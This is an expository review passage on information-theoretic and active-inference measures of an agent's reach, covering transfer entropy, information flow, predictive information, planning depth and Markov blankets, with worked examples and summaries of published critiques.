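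Lizier and colleagues tested this on cellular automata, rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once by a fixed rule. In the automata they used, a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 110, small patterns called gliders travel across a regular background, and researchers had long assumed that gliders carry information along the row. With k = 1, the map of local transfer entropy showed the gliders no more clearly than the raw picture did. With k = 6 or more, the gliders stood out because six past states were enough to predict the repeating background. At one point on a glider's edge, the cell's past gave its actual next state a probability of only 0.16. Adding the left neighbour raised this to about 1, so the local transfer entropy there was 2.65 bits.

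To map an agent's reach, one can compute transfer entropy from the agent to targets at many distances d and delays τ. Suppose each cell in a row copies its left neighbour's previous state, except the first, which is set by a fresh coin toss at every step. The transfer entropy from the first cell to the cell d places away is 1 bit at a delay of d steps and 0 at any other delay. The nonzero values form a diagonal line on the map, which shows that influence travels one cell per step. If each copy has a one in ten chance of being wrong, the values at distances of 1, 2 and 3 cells along the line fall to 0.531, 0.320 and 0.198 bits, as in the line of messengers.

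When the delay is longer than one step, the analyst must choose how much of the target's past to condition on. Conditioning on everything up to the moment before the reading shows when an effect first arrives, while conditioning only on the past up to the moment of the action shows whether the effect is still there, which is closer to a measure of temporal reach.

### Common causes

Transfer entropy can be high even when the source has no influence on the target. Suppose the air pressure rises or falls at random each day, with equal probability. A barometer shows the change the next morning, and the weather follows a day after that. The barometer then predicts the weather perfectly, while the weather's own past doesn't predict it at all, so the transfer entropy from barometer to weather is 1 bit, even though holding the needle still would not change the weather.

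This error can be identified exactly in cellular automata, because the rule determines which cells can affect which. In *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) computed transfer entropy under rule 54 from cells two places away, one step earlier. Influence can travel only one cell per step, so the true influence of these cells is zero everywhere. But the map of transfer entropy looked much like the one for immediate neighbours, because a cell two places away correlates with the cell in between. A map of an agent's reach made this way can therefore extend beyond the region the agent can affect.

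The remedy is to condition on the common cause as well. When Lizier and Prokopenko conditioned on the cells in between, the false transfer disappeared, and conditioning on air pressure would do the same for the barometer. This works only if the analyst knows what the common cause is and has a record of it. That is easy in a cellular automaton, but to measure a person's influence on another town, the analyst would have to record every newspaper that both the person and the town's residents had read.

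### Influence that two causes share

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, raised an objection that applies even without hidden causes. Suppose a lamp has a button that reverses its state, and at each step a person flips a coin and presses the button if it lands heads. The transfer entropy from the person to the lamp is 1 bit. But the presses alone carry no information about the lamp's next state unless we know whether it started on or off, and the lamp's past alone carries none either. The bit comes from the two together, yet transfer entropy assigns all of it to the person.

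This matters less for measuring influence than for tracking where information travels. Pressing the button changes the lamp every time, so 1 bit is a reasonable score for the influence the person exerts.

Their other example, which amounts to a hallway lamp with a switch at each end, is more damaging. If two people set the switches by tossing coins, the transfer entropy from each person to the lamp is 0, although either could change the lamp at any time. Conditioning on the other person's switch raises each transfer entropy to 1 bit, but the total is then 2 bits, and the lamp has only 1 bit of entropy.

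James and colleagues explain both results by dividing what two sources tell us about a target into four parts: what each provides on its own, what both provide redundantly, and what they provide only jointly. Transfer entropy is the source's own part plus the joint part. There is no generally accepted formula for the division, so there is no agreed way to remove the joint part. One proposal is intrinsic transfer entropy. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) explains that if intrinsic transfer entropy equals transfer entropy for a pair of records, there is no joint part to remove.

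### Regulators and predictable agents

Transfer entropy, like mutual information, is 0 for the perfect thermostat, because the room's past already predicts its next temperature. This is a serious problem for measuring the reach of agents with goals. For example, if an engineer keeps a valley from flooding for forty years, the record shows no floods, and the better the engineer does the job, the less transfer entropy can detect in that record.

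*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) gives an example in which more data would not help. Two processes start in opposite states, one at 0 and one at 1, and at every step each copies the other's last state, so both alternate forever. In a second system with the same starting states, each process reverses its own last state and has no connection to the other. The two systems produce identical records, so no measure computed from those records alone could tell them apart. Transfer entropy is 0 for both, although in the first system each process completely determines the other's next state.

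### Short records

Even where transfer entropy is the right measure, it is hard to estimate. The simplest method is to count how often each combination of states occurs. The table gives the average result for two-state processes with 100 recorded transitions.

| Past states of the target, k | Two unrelated coins (true value 0) | Perfect copying (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
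| 10 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

At k = 5 there are 32 possible histories, each occurring about three times, so chance patterns look like influence. At k = 10 there are 1,024 possible histories, and most of the ones that occur appear only once. The history alone then seems to determine the next state, so the source appears to add no information. Removing the target's own patterns requires a long history, as the glider example showed, but a short record has too little data to use one reliably.

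A common check is to shuffle the source's record many times and see what scores arise by chance. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this check becomes unreliable when the agents' behaviour changes over time, as it does while they are still learning.

### Transfer entropy between speakers

Counting doesn't work for conversation, because hardly any sentence occurs twice. Language models avoid this problem by assigning a probability to every possible next word. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) uses one to predict what a speaker will write next, first with the whole conversation available and then with the connection to one other participant's messages blocked. The drop in the log-probability of the actual words is the transfer entropy from that participant.

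In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity, transfer entropy averaged 1.70 bits per token (a word or part of a word) from persuader to listener and 0.05 in the other direction. In 133 recorded counselling sessions, transfer entropy from therapist to client averaged 1.62 in sessions that experts had rated low in quality and 0.76 in those rated high. This fits the theory behind that style of counselling, in which a good therapist follows the client's lead. In synthetic conversations, transfer entropy was 0.52 from speakers set up to think flexibly and 0.46 from those set up to think rigidly.

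These scores still measure prediction, since blocking a message changes what the language model can use but doesn't change what the listener read. A story can change someone's mind without making their next sentence easier to predict. Goodall and colleagues found that transfer was lower when persuaders told personal stories, and they warn that this doesn't mean the stories failed to persuade.

The method needs only a transcript, so one could apply it unchanged to a group of language-model agents. But if the agents ran on the same model, their shared training could act as a common cause. One agent's messages might help predict another's simply because both approach the task in the same way, and one couldn't condition on the training because the transcript doesn't record it.

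### Measuring by intervention

Ay and Polani's alternative is to set the source instead of watching it. They compare this to putting dye in a river to see where the water goes. Their measure, information flow, uses Pearl's do-notation for setting a variable:

I(A→B | do(S)) = Σ_s p(s) Σ_a p(a|do(s)) Σ_b p(b|do(a,s)) log₂ [ p(b|do(a,s)) / Σ_{a'} p(a'|do(s)) p(b|do(a',s)) ]

We hold some other variables S fixed, set the source A to each of its values in turn, and see how much the target B depends on the setting. We then average over the values of S. The table compares the two measures on the examples so far.

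| Source and target | Transfer entropy, in bits | Information flow, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Coin to its copier | 1 | 1 |
| Barometer to weather | 1 | 0 |
| Button to lamp, with the lamp's last state fixed | 1 | 1 |
| One hallway switch to lamp, with the other switch fixed | 0 | 1 |
| Heater to room temperature, with the weather's effect fixed | 0 | 1 |
| One process to the other, each copying the other | 0 | 1 |
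| One process to the other, each reversing itself | 0 | 0 |

The heater's score is based on the assumptions that cold and warm weather are equally likely and that the room leaves its target temperature if the heater does the wrong thing. Under these assumptions, the perfect regulator gets full credit.

To measure causal effect, someone must intervene or know the mechanism well enough to calculate what an intervention would do. Data collected without intervening are sometimes enough, but only if they include every relevant combination of states. Lizier and Prokopenko found that even a cellular automaton may never produce some of these combinations. When they allowed for possible influence from two cells away, they had to calculate the effect from the automaton's rule.

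The choice of S also matters. If nobody fixes the other hallway switch, the flow from one switch to the lamp is 0, because the other person's coin still makes the lamp equally likely to be on or off. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* points out that it is unclear how far a measure based on disturbing a system describes the undisturbed system. It also notes that these flows need not obey a chain rule, so adding the contributions of several sources step by step may not give their joint contribution.

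Information flow also fails to pick out the gliders. Under rule 54, the average transfer entropy from a cell's left neighbour was 0.080 bits and the information flow was 0.523 bits. The flow was about as high in the background as in the gliders, because every cell follows the same rule and changing a neighbour would have changed the result in either place. Lizier and Prokopenko conclude that information flow shows a system's causal structure, while transfer entropy shows where new information is moving through it. If intervention is impossible, they suggest conditioning transfer entropy on all the other direct causes and only the part of the target's past that directly affects it. Conditioning this way gave 0.521 bits, almost the same as the information flow.

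Information flow still measures exerted influence, because it weights each of the source's values by how often the source takes that value. A source that never changes therefore scores 0. Choosing the weights that maximise the flow would turn the measure into a capacity, like empowerment.

### Predictive information

Transfer entropy requires the analyst to name a source and a target. Predictive information requires only one record. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning* (2001), define it as the mutual information between a process's past and its future. If S(T) is the entropy of a stretch of length T, and the process's statistics don't change over time, then a past of length T and a future of length T′ share

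I_pred(T,T′) = S(T) + S(T′) − S(T+T′)

For a series of independent fair coin tosses, the entropy of the whole is the sum of the entropies of its parts, so the predictive information is 0. For a process that repeats every eight steps, the predictive information is 3 bits, which is the amount needed to specify its position in the cycle.

As the record gets longer, predictive information can level off, grow with the logarithm of the record's length, or grow as a power of the length. Bialek and colleagues illustrated all three cases with simulated rows of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. When they fixed the force between neighbouring spins, only the nearest spin helped to predict the next one, and predictive information stayed constant. When they changed the force at random every 400,000 spins, a longer stretch gave a better estimate of the current force, and predictive information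 grew logarithmically. When distant spins also affected one another, there were many forces to learn, and predictive information grew as a power of the length.

Predictive information levels off, for example, in a two-state chain that flips with probability 0.1. Only the last state matters for predicting the future, so the predictive information is 1 − H(0.1), or 0.531 bits, however long the record is.

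A coin of unknown bias behaves differently, because each toss improves the estimate of the bias and so helps to predict all later tosses. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, the predictive information is about 2.7 bits after 100 tosses, 4.4 after 1,000 and 6.0 after 10,000. For a large number of tosses n, it grows as ½ log₂ n. In general, a process with K unknown parameters gives (K/2) log₂ n, so the rate of growth shows how many parameters there are to learn. If the growth follows a power law, no finite number of parameters is enough to describe the process.

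### Structure in time without influence

To find how long the structure in a process lasts, which none of these figures measures, one can leave a gap between the past and the future and measure how much information the past still carries about the future. In the two-state chain, the present state carries 0.531 bits about the next state, 0.079 bits about the state five steps ahead and 0.008 bits about the state ten steps ahead. For the coin of unknown bias, a gap makes no difference, because the bias never changes.

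Yet no toss of that coin affects any other. The predictive information grows without limit and lasts for ever, and all of it comes from the bias, which was there before the first toss. Predictive information measures how far structure extends in time, not what produces it. The tides leave a pebble on a beach wet or dry on a schedule that one could predict years ahead, but the pebble contributes nothing to the tides. Conversely, an agent that tosses a coin to make a decision with large consequences makes its own record less predictable. Like any mutual information, predictive information also can't show the direction of an influence.

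Predictive information has worked better as a drive for robots than it would as a measure of reach. Nihat Ay, Ralf Der and colleagues built controllers that adjust themselves to increase the mutual information between successive sensor readings. A robot that stands still scores 0 because its readings never vary, and one that moves at random scores low because its readings are unpredictable. The drive therefore favours varied but coordinated movement. Other researchers have used predictive information to locate the boundary between an individual and its surroundings.

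### Long-range structure in text

Natural text appears to belong to the power-law class. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) used four language models to measure how uncertain the next character is, given more and more of the preceding text. The uncertainty was still falling at about 10,000 characters of preceding text for web pages, but seemed to level off for poems.

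Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, extended the range with 500 books and 500 long scientific documents. They had language models predict a passage with and without the preceding text, and used the difference to estimate predictive information. The estimate grew as the passage length to the power 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific documents, so doubling both the passage and the text before it raised the estimate by roughly half. It showed no sign of levelling off over a thousandfold range of lengths. *L²M* (2025) had found power-law growth over shorter stretches. Lufkin and colleagues caution that the difference isn't guaranteed to equal the true mutual information, or even to be a bound on it.

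The opening of a book sometimes influences its ending tens of thousands of words later, since the author has to remember which characters have died. But a hidden cause could also produce long-range structure, as the bias does in the coin, so the structure alone doesn't establish influence. A book has one author, one subject and one style throughout, and a reader gradually learns all three. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) models the slowly falling uncertainty as a reader's remaining uncertainty about the rules that generate the text.

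Lufkin and colleagues provide some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. When they shuffled blocks of the earlier text but left the nearest block in place, the earlier text lost some of its predictive value, although its subject and vocabulary were the same. Part of the loss may be due to the models, which learned from text in normal order and may be worse at using shuffled text.

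## How far ahead an agent's model looks in active inference

Predictive information measures how far ahead an observer can see from a record, not whether the agent that left the record was looking ahead. A person who signs a trust deed has some picture of how the money will be used in thirty years, while a thermostat has no picture of anything. Some researchers have therefore proposed measuring reach in time by how far into the future an agent's own model extends. They mean the reach of the agent's goals, not of its influence.

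The proposal comes from active inference, a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others. It holds that agents choose the actions they expect to keep their observations close to those they prefer. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes the version in which time runs in steps. The agent has a generative model, a set of probabilities for how hidden states cause its observations and how its actions change those states. Its preferences are also probabilities. For example, a human's model gives a high probability to a body temperature near 37 degrees, so a fever is an improbable observation and the person acts to avoid it. Preferences can also be translated into rewards. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026), the preference for a state is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

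### Expected free energy

To choose between plans, the agent computes the expected free energy of each one:

G(π) = Σ_τ [ D(Q(o_τ|π) ‖ P(o_τ)) + average of H(o_τ|s_τ) ], summed over future steps τ up to T

Here π is a plan, a fixed sequence of actions (papers on active inference call it a policy). Q(o_τ|π) is the agent's prediction of what it will observe at step τ if it follows the plan, and P(o_τ) is what it would prefer to observe. The first term, risk, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, the average of log₂(Q/P) under Q, which is 0 when the prediction matches the preference. The second term, ambiguity, is how uncertain the observation would be even if the agent knew the hidden state. Lower totals are better, so plans score better when they lead to preferred observations or to informative ones.

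Suppose an agent wants its thermometer to read "warm", and its model encodes this as a probability of 0.9 for "warm" and 0.1 for "cold". It can enter a heated room or one of two sheds, each equally likely to be warm or cold. One shed has a working thermometer and the other has a broken one that reads "warm" or "cold" at random. The agent picks each option with a probability proportional to 2^(−G).

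| Option | Risk, in bits | Ambiguity, in bits | G | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated room | 0.152 | 0 | 0.152 | 0.50 |
| Shed, working thermometer | 0.737 | 0 | 0.737 | 0.33 |
| Shed, broken thermometer | 0.737 | 1 | 1.737 | 0.17 |

The two sheds offer the same chance of a "warm" reading. The agent prefers the first because the reading there would reveal the temperature, an information gain of exactly 1 bit. For an agent that is also unsure of its model's parameters, Da Costa and colleagues add a third term, which rewards observations that would improve the model.

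The last step in the sum, T, is the planning horizon. *Branching Time Active Inference* (Champion, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) adds up the terms for all the steps, while Da Costa and colleagues suggest averaging them so that choices don't become more decisive just because the horizon is longer. Both methods weight every step up to T equally and leave out later steps.

### Planning more steps ahead

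The obvious way to give a model more temporal depth is to increase T, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with T. An agent with 4 actions has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 plans of ten steps, and about 1.1 trillion of twenty. Empowerment has the same problem, but a planner can avoid it more easily because it needs only one good plan and can find one without examining most of the others.

One remedy is to prune plans, dropping any whose expected free energy rises far above that of the best plan so far. People seem to do something similar when they stop thinking a plan through as soon as it leads to a large loss. Da Costa and colleagues think pruning is too weak for long horizons. It may also discard worthwhile plans that begin with a large loss, such as signing a trust deed, which requires legal fees at the start and pays out decades later.

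Champion and colleagues instead use Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures one piece at a time. At each fork, the search follows the branch j with the highest value of

X̄_j + 2C √(2 ln n / n_j)

X̄_j is the average reward found along that branch, n is the number of visits to the fork, n_j is the number of visits to the branch, and C is a constant. The second term is large for rarely visited branches, so the search sometimes returns to them. Full enumeration with 4 actions and 10 steps requires beliefs about ten future steps for each of about a million plans. After 1,000 expansions, a search tree needs about 1,000 sets of beliefs. But few of its branches may reach the tenth step, so the agent may have looked less far ahead than the stated horizon.

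An agent that plans only a few steps ahead can still reach a distant goal. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023), a simulated agent works backwards from its goal to find which states can still lead there, then uses this to avoid dead ends in its short-range plans. The method solved mazes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs.

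### Slow and fast levels

The other way to gain depth is to change the length of a step. Da Costa and colleagues compare a deep temporal model to the hands of a clock. The slow hand ticks once after the fast hand has ticked through a whole episode, so each state at the slow level corresponds to an entire episode at the level below. In *From pixels to planning* (Friston, Heins and colleagues, 2024), the slow state sets both where the faster sequence starts and which path it takes.

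With three levels of 5 steps each, the slowest level spans 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 fast steps. If each level has 4 options per step, each episode has 4⁵ = 1,024 plans to compare. The 125 fast steps contain 31 episodes (one at the top level, five in the middle and 25 at the bottom), for a total of 31,744 plans. A flat planner with the same span would have 4¹²⁵, or about 1.8 × 10⁷⁵, plans to compare.

The saving requires giving up detail, so the top level can't compare plans that differ only in the order of a few fast steps. That loss may be acceptable for distant events, because errors accumulate over long chains of predictions. A model that predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets 300 steps in a row right only 5% of the time. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the fast level predicted better up to about one second ahead, but beyond 1.5 seconds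 a single prediction from the slow level had a smaller error than a chain of fast ones.

Hierarchies also help agents act. *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated robot with a high-level model that chooses among skills and a controller that moves its body. The robot beat the best earlier methods on all three long tasks tested. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) reports that a two-level planner did much better than a flat one in a winding maze. The flat planner also did worse than Q-learning, which learns from experience how good each action is in each state and never looks ahead.

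The slow levels of a model don't always contribute to planning. For example, someone can recognise a waltz over many seconds without deciding anything. *‘Seeing the Dark’* distinguishes the stability that a perceptual hierarchy provides from the temporal "thickness" of a model that compares courses of action, and only this thickness is relevant to an agent's goals.

### Depth as a horizon of concern

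*Am I Self-Conscious?* (Friston, 2018) gives the main argument for treating temporal depth as more than an engineering detail. Anything that stays alive, even a virus, keeps returning to a limited set of states and can be described as avoiding surprising ones. But the consequences of an action come after it, so a system can infer them only if it has a model of the future. Such a system can compare several futures and select one, whereas natural selection works on whole organisms in the present. Friston distinguishes a virus from a vegan by this difference, and suggests that a temporally thick model, one that extends into the future, makes a creature an agent with a self. On this view, people lose consciousness when their models become as temporally thin as a virus's.

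Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, set a similar threshold for cognition. A bacterium adjusts its behaviour to important cues, but they reserve "cognition" for organisms that can detach from the present and consider what would happen if they acted differently. This threshold doesn't measure how much further a person reaches than a dog.

In *Temporal depth in a coherent self and in depersonalization*, Tolchinsky, Levin and colleagues (2025) define temporal depth as how far ahead an agent looks when planning, and explicitly relate it to the time axis of Levin's cognitive light cone. They also propose, but have yet to test, that a collapse of this depth causes dissociative experiences, in which people feel detached from themselves. In their account, healthy people expand their temporal depth when they make long-term plans and shrink it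 when they lose themselves in a book. This makes temporal depth awkward as a measure of goal scale, because a person absorbed in a book still has long-term goals, such as saving for grandchildren. The measure would have to use the greatest depth the agent can achieve, or its depth at the moment of decision.

*The emergence of subjective temporality* (Bellingrath, 2024) uses active inference to explain a different kind of extension in time, the felt width of the present moment. Bellingrath proposes that this width comes from simulating oneself in moments just past or about to arrive. The person signing the trust deed has a felt present of ordinary width but a plan that covers thirty years, so the two quantities need separate names.

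The formula gives the proposal some support that doesn't depend on any view about selves or consciousness. An agent with a horizon of ten steps can't base its choices on what happens at step eleven, unless something it cares about within the ten steps stands in for that later outcome. For example, a squirrel could store food for the winter without planning that far ahead, because it prefers its nuts buried.

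### An agent with a horizon of 300 steps

Taheri Yeganeh, Jafari and Matta (2025), in *Deep Active Inference Agents for Delayed and Long-Horizon Environments*, built an agent that switches identical machines on and off at a simulated workstation in a car factory, to save energy without losing much production. Its preferences concern energy use and output over the past eight hours. It may take thousands of actions in that time, so it can tell almost nothing from the next observation about whether its last action was good.

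The agent's model takes the current state and a description of the network that picks the actions, and predicts the situation 300 steps later in a single jump, without searching a tree. The agent then uses the expected free energy of that prediction to adjust the network. In simulations of one month, it used 12.49% less energy than leaving every machine on and lost 2.59% of production, which comes to about 10% less energy per part. Deep Q-networks, which learn the value of actions and have no model to look ahead with, saved between 2.46% and 10.87% of the energy and lost between 0.40% and 4.82% of production, depending on how their designers weighted energy against output. The best of them used about 7% less energy per part. The active inference agent could also learn good behaviour with a horizon of 1,000 steps.

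The horizon is a doubtful measure of what the agent is concerned with, even here, where it is a number in the code. Three hundred steps are only a fraction of a window that spans thousands of actions. Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues also note that training extends the network's effective horizon beyond the nominal 300 steps. Once trained, the network can choose an action from the current observation alone. The Q-networks have a depth of zero by this measure, yet they save energy over the same month.

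### Different depths, same behaviour

A researcher can't observe a dog's planning horizon directly and has to write down a generative model for the dog, but models with very different horizons may fit the same behavior. Suppose a dog crosses three rooms to reach a sausage. A model in which it plans three steps ahead and prefers to eat sausage fits this behavior. So does a model in which it plans one step ahead and prefers a stronger smell of sausage, because following the smell leads it through the same three rooms.

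This can be done quite generally. Take a planner that always looks ten steps ahead, in a world without noise that it observes fully, and picks the plan with the largest total reward. For every state, work out the most it could collect in nine further steps, and add that to the state's own reward. A planner that looks one step ahead and uses the new rewards will make the same choices. The depth is now in the preferences instead of the horizon. (Whether a brain contains such a model at all, or only behaves "as if" it did, is a further dispute, and Friston, in *The Physics of ‘As If’*, allows more than one reading.)

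Defenders reply that researchers can compare models by their evidence, which is the probability a model gives to the observed choices, averaged over its possible parameter values. A model that could have fitted almost anything therefore scores badly. Suppose the researcher shuts the last door while the dog watches and leaves a longer way round open. The planning model predicts that the dog will take the long way with probability 0.9, and the smell model with probability 0.3. If the dog does so in 8 of 10 trials, the evidence favours the planning model by (0.9/0.3)⁸ × (0.1/0.7)², or about 134 to 1.

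This is a good answer when an experimenter can find a situation in which the models predict different actions. The one-step planner with the converted rewards will always choose the same actions as the ten-step planner while the world stays the same, so watching them for longer won't tell them apart. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledged that there was no general way to find the best model for complex behaviour in a real environment, and that theorists could write models by hand only for simple tasks.

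### Foresight without power, and power without foresight

Even with better evidence, a model's depth could overstate an agent's influence, because an agent can predict events it cannot affect. An astronomer, for example, can predict an eclipse centuries ahead. The formula for G partly handles this, because if every plan leads to the same prediction for some step, that step adds the same amount to every plan's total and does not affect the choice between them. One could therefore count depth only up to the last step at which the agent's plans lead to different predictions.

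But those differences are still in the model. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) distinguishes the generative model from the generative process, which is how the world actually produces observations and which the model only approximates. A farmer who dances for rain has a model in which the dance changes the harvest six months later, although in the world it does not. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that careful planning can make such errors worse, because a planner that searches its model for the best outcome will tend to find the places where the model is too optimistic, and the resulting plan may be impossible to carry out.

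A controller that looks only a short way ahead can still have lasting effects. A thermostat wired to a floodgate could flood a valley without modeling even the next minute. Friston's example of a thin system, a virus, plans nothing, yet a pandemic can change cities, laws and families for generations. Measured by temporal depth, the virus's reach is almost zero, which is reasonable for its goals but badly underestimates its influence.

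## Markov blankets as a measure of an agent's spatial extent

Every measure so far requires someone to specify which variables belong to the agent and which to the world. This is easy for a thermostat or a dog, but harder for an ant colony, a company, or a virus that needs an infected cell's machinery to copy itself. If we could locate an agent's boundary from statistics alone, we could measure how much space the agent takes up and would know where to look for its actions and senses. The Markov blanket, a concept from the literature that produced active inference, is a candidate for this boundary.

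### Parents, children and the children's other parents

Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as an aid to calculating with Bayesian networks. In these diagrams, an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first, and no path of arrows leads back to its start. A variable's parents have arrows into it, and its children have arrows from it. Its Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. If Z is what lies inside, B the blanket and S everything else, then

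p(z, s | b) = p(z | b) p(s | b)

or, equivalently, I(Z;S|B) = 0. Once you know the blanket, the rest of the network has nothing to add about the inside, so a statistician estimating Z can ignore it.

*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with seven variables. Variable 5 has parents 2 and 3 and children 6 and 7, and the children have another parent, variable 4. The blanket of variable 5 is therefore 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, and only variable 1 lies outside.

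The hallway lamp shows why the blanket includes the children's other parents. If you know that the lamp is lit, you can work out the position of one switch from the position of the other. Knowing the lamp's state makes the two switches dependent, so the blanket of one switch has to include the other.

### Sensory and active states

In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) used Markov blankets to explain living things. He divides the blanket into sensory states, which the outside influences but the inside doesn't, and active states, which the inside influences but the outside doesn't. Inside and outside affect each other only through the blanket. In a thermostat, the temperature reading is a sensory state, the relay is an active state, the circuit between them is internal, and the room is external.

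Friston argued that short-range forces are enough to produce Markov blankets, and supported this with a simulated "primordial soup" of particles. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2021) describe his procedure in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. At the end of the run, Friston recorded which particles affected which electrochemically and picked the eight most densely coupled as the internal states. He then identified the blanket by tracing their parents, their children and the children's other parents. The blanket particles surrounded the internal ones like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues think this is unsurprising when the particles are densely packed and interact only at short range. They also point out that Friston left the Newtonian forces between the particles out of the network without explaining why.

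### Many insides in one chain

Friston had to pick the eight internal particles before looking for their blanket. To see how much depends on such a choice, suppose the line of messengers, with its one in ten error rate, has five members, A to E. A tosses a coin to choose "yes" or "no". Every row in this table satisfies the independence condition exactly.

| Inside | Blanket | Outside |
|---|---|---|
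| A | B | C, D, E |
| C | B, D | A, E |
| A, B | C | D, E |
| B, C | A, D | E |
| C, D, E | B | A |
| A, E | B, D | C |

For example, A and C share 0.320 bits of information, but none once B is known. There are 14 insides that have a blanket with something left outside it. Each contains one to three messengers, and three of them aren't continuous stretches of the line. The independence condition rules out some divisions of the world, but it doesn't pick out one agent.

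### Blankets within blankets

Supporters regard this abundance as an advantage, because parts with their own blankets can form a larger system that also has one. In the chain, C has the blanket B and D, while B, C and D treated as a single unit have the blanket A and E. Kirchhoff and colleagues propose that life has this structure throughout, with "Markov blankets of Markov blankets" from DNA and organelles up to cells, whole organisms and parts of the local environment.

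On this view, an agent has a spatial extent at each scale: a fraction of a millimetre for a liver cell, about fifteen centimetres for the liver, under two metres for the person and perhaps a kilometre for the village. The blanket does not have to be a surface. Bruineberg and colleagues quote a 2018 paper by Ramstead, Badcock and Friston that gives the surface of a cell and well-chosen nodes of the World Wide Web around a province as examples.

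Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that Markov blankets are too common to identify organisms, since even two coupled pendulums have them. They call a system autonomous only if it can change how it is coupled to its surroundings, which an animal can do but a pendulum can't. They call this ability adaptive active inference.

### The edge of the agent and the edge of its influence

Even a blanket that everyone agreed on would mark the agent's boundary but not the limits of what it can affect. Messenger A's blanket is B alone, yet A shares 0.125 bits with E, at the far end of the line. A person who signs a trust deed can have a longer reach than a neighbour who never leaves the house, though both take up the same amount of room. A large body can also have a short reach, as when a honey fungus spreads through several square kilometres of forest but has little effect beyond it.

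An agent affects the outside only through its blanket's active states, so these are the natural choice for the actions in the formula for empowerment. But moving the blanket changes which effects count as influence and which count as part of the agent's size. Kirchhoff and colleagues mention spiders, which detect their prey through vibrations in the web. If the web is part of the spider, the spider is half a metre wide and its web is a sense organ; otherwise, the spider is one centimetre wide and influences half a metre of its surroundings. Researchers can compare extents and influence capacities between agents only if they have drawn all the blankets by the same rule.

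### A boundary in the model or in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues doubt that there is such a rule. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a diagram that a scientist draws, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries that a system must maintain to exist. In their view, much of the literature slides from one to the other, and so treats a property of the diagram as a property of the system. Pearl blankets are well established, but they can't be used to settle where minds or organisms end. Friston blankets might settle this, but only with further philosophical assumptions, and the answer would then depend mostly on those assumptions.

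Their best example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer strikes the tendon, neurons in the spine fire, and the leg kicks. The same neurons also fire when the patient's cortex sends a command to kick. Suppose we take the cortical command as the inside. The spinal neurons are its child, so they belong to the blanket, and the hammer is the child's other parent, so it belongs to the blanket too. This makes the doctor's hammer part of the patient's boundary. If we take the spinal neurons as the inside instead, anyone else who moves the leg becomes part of the boundary. We would leave the hammer out because we already know where the patient ends, which is what the blanket was meant to determine.

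The blanket's location also depends on how much detail the network includes. The hammer acts on the tendon, the tendon on the muscle and the muscle on a nerve, and a network that includes these steps puts the blanket in a different place from one that leaves them out. Scientists usually choose the simplest network that fits their data, so brain scans that average over thousands of neurons will never yield a blanket around a single neuron.

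Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that there is only one kind of Markov blanket, used in two mathematical settings. Similarly, the number 1 is the same number among the whole numbers, where nothing lies between it and 2, and among the real numbers, where infinitely many numbers do. Ramstead also denies that the theory is metaphysics, arguing that a model of an organism's boundary, like other models in physics, can be a useful fiction that scientists test against data and improve.

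*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) proposes a range of positions between treating a blanket as a mere tool and treating it as a real boundary. A researcher can start with the blanket as a tool and add to the model what is known about the boundary, such as how a cell produces its own membrane. The more of the mechanism the model includes, the better it supports claims about the real boundary.

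A third reply accepts the mapmaking metaphor and extends it to the things being modelled. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) describes the theory as a way of mapping things that themselves act like maps of their surroundings. A scientist who models an animal as modelling its surroundings must keep track of two models, but needn't confuse either with the animal.

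These replies answer the charge of confusion fairly well, but they don't help much with measuring extent. If blankets are useful fictions, an agent's extent depends on the model, and even within a single model the chain of messengers has 14 possible insides. Seth and colleagues' suggestion is more promising, but the result then depends largely on the added biology, as Bruineberg and colleagues said it would. Two other commentaries are more pessimistic. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that Friston blankets can't do what the theory requires even if one accepts them, and *There is no “inference within a model”* argues that neither kind of blanket can settle the philosophical dispute between internalists and externalists.

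### Two definitions that come apart

Another difficulty is mathematical. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) identify two definitions of the blanket in Friston's work and prove by counterexample that neither implies the other. The first is about the system's dynamics and requires that the inside and the outside not act on each other directly. The second is about its long-run statistics and requires that, at any one moment, the inside and the outside be independent given the blanket.

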